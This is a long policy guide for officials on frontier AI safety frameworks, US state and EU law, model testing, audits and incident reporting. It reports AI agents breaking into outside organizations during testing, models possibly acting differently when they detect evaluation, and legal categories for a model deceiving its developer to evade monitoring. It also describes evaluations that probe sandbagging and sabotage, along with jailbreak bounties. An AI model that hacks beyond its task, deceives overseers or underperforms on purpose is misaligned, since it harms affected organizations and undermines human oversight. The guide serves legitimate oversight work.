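California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. In a clause METR quotes, the law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The words "comply with" turn a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, although the company still chooses what to promise. For example, it must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but the law doesn't set them.

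Under California law, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI could plainly violate its statement "We do not deploy", but xAI could hardly violate a clause about procedures it "may utilize". The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely. It handles revisions better, because it requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

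The law's $500 million revenue threshold leaves out companies that have a powerful model but little revenue. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this might require new legislation.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, will have to publish transparency reports about their models, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and be able to write rules, which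 could later make the law's requirements more precise.

The final RAISE Act has weaker penalties than the original. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum fines are now a tenth of what they were: $1 million instead of $10 million for a first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million for each later one. New York also replaced a definition of "large" developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold.

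Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, it largely follows the California and New York laws. An earlier text of the bill required a company's framework to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, the criteria that would trigger an update, and the company's review of its safeguards before it used a model extensively in-house. This would give officials something specific to look for, although the bill let each company set its own criteria.

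Illinois also requires a third-party audit. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that says in December 2026 that it "complies with Illinois law" has therefore not yet had to produce a framework or pass an audit under that law. The maximum fines match New York's. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, and private citizens have no right to sue under the law, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

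Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will use one set of procedures across the country. But the fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by an attorney general would be embarrassing, but a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release date is unlikely to delay it because of the fine alone.

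### The European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns duties based on the computing power used to train a model, not the company's revenue. Computing power is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as many, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and the company has additional duties. These duties apply even to a small company if its model is that large. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they also apply to open-source models with systemic risk.

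Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, a detailed set of commitments. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. California law requires companies to publish their frameworks, so a minister outside the EU may learn more from what a company publishes under that law.

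The Code is stricter than SB 53 about what the framework must contain. METR quotes a measure that requires companies to define "measurable" risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Without one, a company whose model had reached every defined level would have no rule for handling higher levels of risk.

Signing is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, May 2026) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and called Meta the most prominent company that had not signed. Meta must still obey the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail.

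The framework rules and their enforcers compare as follows.

| Law | Who must have a framework | When the duty begins | Who can impose or seek penalties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Already in force | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general; a new state office enforces some provisions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
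| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code signatories whose models pose systemic risk | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The European fine is much larger than the American ones. Christoph calculated that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

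Companies had a year to comply before the European Commission could punish them. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's announcement the next day, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For models put on the market before August 2025, companies generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

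The Commission can first demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a company to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. This could make a loosely worded promise enforceable if the Commission insists on precise terms. Rules that took effect on August 10, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, set out how companies must provide access and how they can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

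The European Commission described "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and planned to use its formal powers if the dialogues weren't enough. Such talks may fix problems quickly, but outsiders may not learn what the problems were.

The AI Office also has limited staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

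### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that the Commission had sent formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen didn't name the developers, but she told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions are about what companies actually do, which nobody can learn from a framework alone.

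Accounts of the scale of the EU's information requests differ. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and that a smaller, unnamed group received questions about safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, put the number at more than 30 without separating the two kinds of questions. An official who hears that "the EU is investigating 30 companies over safety" should ask which questions each company received.

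Companies must answer a formal request from the Commission. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. A formal request is therefore stronger than a voluntary exchange, as the experience of two companies suggests. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked into outside organizations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

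These cases may also show a limit of the law. Lawyers told journalists that the AI Act might not cover the testing of models, because it exempts research. If they are right, a company could have serious duties for a model it sells but far fewer while the same model is still in the laboratory, where these incidents began. A better-written framework wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about how far the law extends.

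In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It was still gathering facts in late November, and a request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

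Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged European leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. The groups also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Verification requires staff who can judge whether a company's answers are true, as well as the legal power to demand them.

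Outsiders can report problems to the Commission, but they can't impose penalties. Since August, any person or organization has been able to use the AI Office's Complaint Tool to report an alleged violation by a provider of AI systems that the office supervises.

### An hour with a framework

Someone with no technical training can learn a lot from a framework in an hour by following one risk all the way through it.

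1. **Find the current version (five minutes).** Download it from the company's own website and note the version number and date. Press coverage and comparisons may quote a version that the company has since replaced.

2. **Follow one risk (twenty minutes).** Choose biological weapons or cyberattacks, which most frameworks cover. Copy out the sentence that sets the threshold, the one that lists the safeguards, the one that names who decides, and the one about what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. If one of these sentences doesn't exist, ask the company about it.

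3. **Look at the verbs (ten minutes).** Search the document for "may", "consider", "aim", "appropriate" and "reasonable". Many of these words will be harmless, so a simple count is a poor measure. They matter when they appear in one of the four sentences just copied.

4. **Search for competitors (five minutes).** Try "other developers", "competitors", "uniquely" and "marginal". If the company can relax a safeguard because of what another company has released, find out whether it must announce this and who has to approve it.

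5. **Compare it with the previous version (ten minutes).** Any word processor can mark the differences between two documents. Look at the same four sentences and then for the company's explanation of any change. A company that SB 53 covers must publish a justification for a material one.

6. **Check one release against it (ten minutes).** Open the system card for the company's newest model and search for the name of the threshold. See whether the company reports a result for it, which safeguards it applied, and who approved the release. Whether the threshold is in the right place is a question for a specialist, but anyone can see whether the company reported against its own rule.

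## Who tested the models, and what do the tests establish?

The company that builds a model is usually the first to test it, and it reports the results in the system card. An official will mostly hear the conclusion, such as "below our High threshold". To reach that conclusion, the company picks a danger, chooses a task that can stand in for it, tries to get the model's best performance on the task, and compares the score with some standard. If any of these steps is weak, the conclusion doesn't follow, even when every number in the card is correct.

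### From a test score to "below our threshold"

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran two websites about AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why their test results meant that their models were safe, though the models often seemed to do well on biology and hacking tests. He also thought that the companies weren't drawing out their models' full abilities, and that they published too little for outsiders to tell how much they were missing.

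Testers call this drawing-out "elicitation". They can give a model more time, better tools or more attempts, and they can use a "helpful-only" version, which the company hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. These choices can change a score a lot. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a typical hacking exercise on each attempt, regardless of how its other attempts go. If testers allow one attempt per exercise, the model scores about 10%. If they allow 12 attempts and count the exercise as solved when any of them succeeds, it scores about 72%, and with 30 attempts about 96%.

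Companies use different numbers of attempts in their tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI counted up to 12 attempts in some of its cyber tests of GPT-5.5 and Meta up to 30 for Muse Spark, while Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.7 on single attempts in one of its tests. An official therefore can't rank the three companies' models by comparing their percentage scores. All three companies described their methods, but the institute found no description of elicitation from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

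Even a well-run test proves little unless someone said beforehand what score would count as dangerous. Google DeepMind uses an "alert threshold" as an early warning. It reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but, after more testing, not the dangerous level. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 without assigning the model to a risk tier. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research partly because a senior official, after watching how staff used the model, judged that it couldn't replace experienced researchers. Opus 4.7's card also included results from research tasks, but Anthropic did not use them for the decision.

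Tests also become less informative once models solve nearly all of the exercises, because the scores no longer show the limit of their ability. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one set of hacking exercises, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models were close to the maximum score on tests of this type.

Scores are also hard to interpret without a human comparison. If a model answers 60% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, that might be worse than a student or better than most specialists. The most direct comparison is an "uplift trial", in which researchers randomly give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then see how much better the first group does. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of such a trial for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Anthropic had run two for Opus 4.6 but none for its successor, Opus 4.7.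 OpenAI hadn't mentioned a randomized one since GPT-5. An outside laboratory had run a trial that included an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Trials with people are slow, and companies release new models every few months, so an official should ask which model the latest trial used.

Two further problems are harder to see from a model card. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such detection may be more common than the company believes. A company may also change a model after testing it. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. The changes may well have been harmless, but the model card didn't mention them.

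Once a company concedes that a model has reached a threshold, it needs a different kind of test to show that its safeguards work. Some companies pay outsiders to try to break them. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new "universal" jailbreak, one that gets past its safeguards across many questions. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to fully defeat GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. Paying people to find flaws is a fairly good sign that a company is careful. But participants in both programs had to sign confidentiality agreements, so the public depends on the companies to report what the participants found. xAI's program covered ordinary security flaws but not the behavior of its models.

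### Reading a card backwards

Once an official has found a system card's conclusion about a threshold, the quickest way to check it is to work backwards from the reason the company gives. The official can look for the test behind that reason, the version of the model tested, the score that would have changed the decision, and the people whose performance the company used for comparison. If any of these is missing, the official can reasonably ask the company about it, though the answer is sometimes in another document. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card, for instance, refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for more details of the tests.

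A published checklist can help with the technical parts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because companies often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. Developers can use it to write a model card, and readers can use it to see what a card leaves out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. The companies published those reports before the standard existed, so they couldn't have followed it, but companies releasing models in late 2026 can.

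STREAM's 28 criteria measure how well a company reports a test, not how dangerous the model is. A company could meet all of them while describing a dangerous model. The first version also leaves out cybersecurity and loss of control. A minister's office can still ask a company to fill in the checklist for its newest model and explain each gap, and staff don't need expertise in biology to see which entries are blank.

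Stein-Perlman went further and judged the companies' reasoning, card by card, on AISafetyClaims.org, a site he launched in 2025. He also stopped maintaining his other site, AI Lab Watch, in September 2025. His questions remain useful to officials, but his verdicts are about earlier models and don't cover any that a company is likely to discuss with them now.

### Who the outside testers are

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It began work in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years. Its tests cover subjects including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. CAISI, its US counterpart, tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities before release.

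METR and Apollo Research are private groups. METR studies how far models can automate AI research and whether people might lose control of them. Apollo checks whether models deceive people by pursuing hidden aims, sabotaging work or deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used Apollo for their spring 2026 models, so their assurances about deception rest partly on the same group's methods.

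There aren't many such testers. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. So a company can truthfully say it "gave METR access" even if METR never evaluated the model.

### The terms that decide what a test is worth

The Future of Life Institute asked companies what testing outsiders did on their models before release. The five replies in its July 2026 index describe models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2.

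| Company and model | Outside testers it named | Fullest access it gave | Longest access | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Helpful-only version, no filters | Two to three weeks | Testers, with OpenAI's approval for work done before release |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | No answer | No answer | Testers, after review by Anthropic |
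| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Google DeepMind, in its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Helpful-only version, no filters | No answer | No answer |
| Z.ai | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral didn't return the survey, and the institute found no public account of outside testing before release for their flagship models. Anthropic, which came first in the index overall, left several of these questions blank. Its system card filled some of the gaps: the UK institute had examined versions of Opus 4.7 before release, including the model's written reasoning.

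The level of access testers get matters because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. If testers ask the ordinary product to plan a cyberattack and it declines, they learn something about its safeguards but little about what it could do without them. The survey listed five levels of access. OpenAI and Meta reported the third, and Google DeepMind reported the second, in which the filters are off but the model may still refuse. No company reported letting testers retrain the model or examine its internal workings directly, although the EU's Code of Practice lists access to some of those workings as an example of what an outside evaluator might need. All three companies that answered a question about request limits capped the number of requests testers could make, but allowed them more than ordinary customers.

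Two or three weeks of testing may be long enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, since one clear success proves it. If the testers fail, that is much weaker evidence that the model can't do it, because they may have run out of time or ideas, and criminals will have months with the released product. When a company cites an outside test as reassurance, an official should ask how long the testers had.

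The survey also covered whether outside tests came before the company's own staff began using the model widely. Meta said they did, and OpenAI said they came afterwards. A test that finishes a week before the public release can't prevent harm inside a company whose employees have already used the model for a month.

OpenAI said it had no financial ties to CAISI, the UK institute or METR, but did not say the same of Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio. It offers payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says the payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays testers and gave a similar assurance. Payment alone shouldn't disqualify a test, because skilled testers need wages. But when a company calls its testers "independent", a minister should know whether it has financial ties to them.

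Control over publication may be the most revealing term of a testing agreement. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a model once it is public, but they need its approval to publish findings from before the release. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system card, as Google DeepMind does over its own cards. These rules can protect real secrets, and METR reported after one such review that it had not changed its conclusions or tone for OpenAI. Any official can ask a tester for the same statement. It is harder to tell why a tester has published nothing, because OpenAI says that CAISI and the UK institute sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

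Developers increasingly have to disclose some of these facts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarize, by the time they release a new frontier model, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the New York and Illinois laws contain the same rule. The European Commission's safety requests of August 2026 also covered evaluators' access.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On December 1, 2026, the UK institute published a test that supports OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the model that rating when it launched it in November. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical in two ways. It might find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it might devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI explained these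 criteria before it released GPT-6 Astra, and said then that it could not rule out this level for that model.

For the test, the institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's earlier networks contained a deliberate weak path for a model to find, but this one has "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the network with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The testers used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13.

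GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to remain secure for much longer. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's smaller, weakly defended network, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

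The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed. With a true success rate of 78%, it would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The finding doesn't depend on a perfect record, though, because even 78% would be alarming at that price.

The test's conditions limit what it establishes. The AI Security Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sensibly concludes that the test doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. To judge that, an official would need evidence about the safeguards. The test also doesn't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors', because the institute tested only OpenAI's. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra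 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other companies' models later.

Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second route to Critical, an attack on a well-defended target. The first route concerns flaws in many real systems, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by OpenAI's outside tester Irregular, is a better source on it. Irregular set the model challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated Easy, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. The model did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are evidently rough. It is unclear whether these results amount to flaws in "many" critical systems, because OpenAI's definition gives no number. However, the model needs to satisfy only one of the two routes, and the institute concluded that its results supported the rating for both Astra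 models.

This is among the best public evidence currently available on a frontier model. A government body designed the test, ran it before release, published the result under its own name and disclosed the flaws. The conclusion also commits OpenAI to stricter safeguards, which makes the rating more believable, although a company may partly welcome a reputation for having the most powerful model.

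### Anthropic's biology threshold

On November 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

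The September card for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, sets out both thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5.1 had reached this threshold, and therefore added safeguards to Fable 5.1 when releasing it. A model reaches the higher one if it can effectively replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it.

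The higher threshold is far harder to test than a break-in. In Zero Energy, a model either took over the network or didn't. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a new weapon, so testers use indirect tasks and compare the model with very few people. Someone must then judge whether good results on those tasks mean the model could replace an expert. Mowshowitz, who agreed with Anthropic's decision in November, doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

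Anthropic had also revised the threshold for new weapons shortly before, and its August risk report has a section on the change. Anyone comparing the November decision with one from early 2026 needs to know that the standard was different, though the revision may have been an improvement. An official could ask Anthropic whether Mythos 5.2 would have crossed the old threshold.

The judgment has less outside support than in OpenAI's case. The November card includes a report by METR, but the contents list in Mowshowitz's commentary places it apart from the biology section, and METR specializes in testing how models work autonomously. For Opus 4.7 in the spring, the only outside tester Anthropic had named in its survey answer was the UK institute, which tested cybersecurity. Anthropic has a legitimate reason not to publish the details of its biology tests, but it could still let a government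 laboratory examine them and publish a one-line opinion on whether the conclusion was reasonable.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic was wrong or that OpenAI is more honest. OpenAI concluded that its model could do something, which an outsider could confirm by watching the model do it. Anthropic concluded that its model could not, which failed attempts can't fully prove. OpenAI had the same difficulty in the spring, when it placed GPT-5.5 below Critical because the model hadn't independently produced complete, working attacks on well-defended real targets. A "below the threshold" conclusion from any company deserves more questions than an "above" one because it is harder to prove and lets the company release a model with fewer restrictions.

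### Testing a model is different from auditing a company

An audit examines the company, whereas all the tests described so far examine a model. Auditors check whether the company ran the tests its framework requires, whether the right person approved the release, and whether the security controls it described exist. A model could do well in every outside test even if its developer had skipped half of its own procedures. Following the procedures perfectly doesn't guarantee safety either, because a company with poor procedures could still release a dangerous model.

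Companies have offered far more of the first kind of check than the second. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that any of the nine companies had hired outsiders to verify the internal safety tests of its flagship model and the conclusions it drew from them. The institute did praise Anthropic's framework for committing to third-party audits. If a company says its safety work has been "independently verified", an official should ask whether the outsiders checked the model, the company's test records or its compliance with its own rules.

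The most limited form of audit is a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether staff followed the company's own framework. This avoids arguments about what the rules should be, but it works only for firm requirements, such as holding a committee meeting before a release.

More ambitious audits require deeper access, but an official can't tell from the word "audit" alone how much an auditor saw. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded, proposed a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. Using this scale, a minister could ask a company which level its audit had reached, and the company could not easily present a brief inspection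 as a thorough one.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, the auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor then states whether the company "substantially complied" with its framework duties, describes its methods and discloses any conflicts of interest. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Since the audit measures compliance, a company with an undemanding framework should find it easier to pass.

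The Illinois law also tries to keep auditors independent. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. But the company still hires and pays the auditor. An auditor that delivers a damaging report may lose next year's contract, and other AI companies might avoid it too. That is a serious threat to a small firm because there are only a handful of possible clients.

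Financial auditors have long faced this conflict. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning consulting fees from it, and kept approving its accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Even with a ban on paying for favorable results, Andersen would still have had a reason to keep a valuable client happy.

Governments could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor themselves and paying it from a fund that all the companies pay into. A lighter rule would let the company choose the auditor but give it a fixed term of several years, so that the company couldn't dismiss it over one bad report. Six companies have agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. When one of them announces its choice, an official can ask who can dismiss the auditor and whether a dismissed auditor would be free to publicly explain what it had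 found.

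## What do incident disclosures reveal about a company?

Testers and auditors try to find problems before they cause harm. After an incident, an official can ask simpler questions: how long the company took to notice, whom it told and what it changed. The answers are mostly names and dates, so checking them takes no technical training.

Until recently, AI companies had published few rules for reporting serious incidents. In a November review, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no incident-reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Z.ai told the institute that it had a written emergency plan, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published misuse reports, which describe how they caught criminals and state-backed groups trying to exploit their models. These differ from incident reports, in which a company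 admits its own failures.

### What companies must report

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or came close to causing, severe harm, but each law defines it differently. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident." One is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Another is loss of control over a model, and a third is theft of or tampering with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies have to report these two only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth, which requires no injury, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

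The list was once broader, but amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the clause on model weights, a company would not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model unless someone was hurt as a result.

New York's definition uses much of the same wording, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows, but the state's deadline is shorter. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice covers more kinds of harm and sets a separate deadline for each.

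| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or compromised weights causing death or injury; dangerous deception of the developer | Largely the same as California | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, in the order above, from learning of the model's involvement |
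| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Yearly anonymized summary from January 1, 2027 | Yearly anonymized summary from January 1, 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports |

Both states also require a company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's version is in the State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting clause of the RAISE Act, which is not yet in force.

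New York's deadline runs from when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished. But none of the deadlines runs from the incident itself, so a company that never looks for incidents will rarely miss a deadline.

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show how much the definitions matter. Nobody reported an injury, so California's injury clauses probably didn't apply, and lawyers could argue over whether the deception clause did. The EU Code requires companies to report breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, but whether the AI Act covers testing at all is disputed.

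No official summary of these reports was due by early December 2026. California's first one will be anonymous, so it may give the number of incidents but not the companies involved. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. They can still pass reports to other parts of government, and the exemption doesn't stop a company from sharing its own copy. A minister can ask a company how many reports it has filed in each place and whether it will share them in confidence.

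### Why a high count can be good news

Anthropic's count of break-ins by its models rose from three on July 30, 2026, to four on September 9 because the company found one from January that it had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about.

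Someone who only counted disclosures would have concluded that Anthropic was becoming less safe over those six weeks. The number that a company discloses is the product of four things:

incidents disclosed = amount of activity × incidents per unit of activity × share detected × share disclosed

Only the number of incidents per unit of activity measures how dangerous a company's operations are. Suppose, with invented figures, that company A discloses 12 incidents in a year and company B discloses 3. Company A still has the lower rate of disclosed incidents if its activity is more than four times company B's.

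| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents disclosed | 12 | 3 |
| Tasks its AI agents carried out | 6 million | 500,000 |
| Disclosed incidents per million tasks | 2 | 6 |
| Share of its incidents that it detects and discloses | 80% | 25% |
| Actual incidents | 15 | 12 |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 2.5 | 24 |

B seems four times as safe by raw count, but three times as dangerous per task. After allowing for the incidents that each company missed or kept quiet about, B is nearly ten times as dangerous. An outsider might get the first three rows from the companies, but nobody knows the fourth exactly. Chance also matters with numbers this small. A company that averages six incidents a year would have three or fewer in about 15% of years without changing anything.

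Driverless cars are much easier to compare. A crash leaves damage and often involves someone outside the company, and US regulators require operators to report crashes. The cars also record their mileage, so anyone with both figures can calculate crashes per mile and compare that rate with human drivers' rate. The comparison needs care because a mile on an empty freeway is easier than a mile downtown. But miles are still a more consistent unit than AI "tasks", which might be anything from a one-line question to a 15-hour attack on a simulated network.

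A company's incident rate depends heavily on which tests it counts. Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The smaller set consisted of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, while the larger one included many tests unrelated to hacking. The smaller set is the better guide to how risky those cybersecurity tests are, but a company that wanted to look good would quote the larger one. Anthropic published both figures, so readers can choose between them. A government could ask every developer how many hours its agents ran with live internet access, how many incidents it found, and how it searched for them.

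All four Anthropic break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, and each resulted from a misconfigured internet connection. Four incidents with one cause are less worrying than four with different causes, as long as the company fixes that cause. If the same failure turned up again next year, Anthropic could not attribute it to better detection.

Governments influence how much companies disclose. If ministers punish whichever company discloses the most incidents, the others have a reason to search for them less thoroughly. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", presumably to make companies less afraid to report.

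### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

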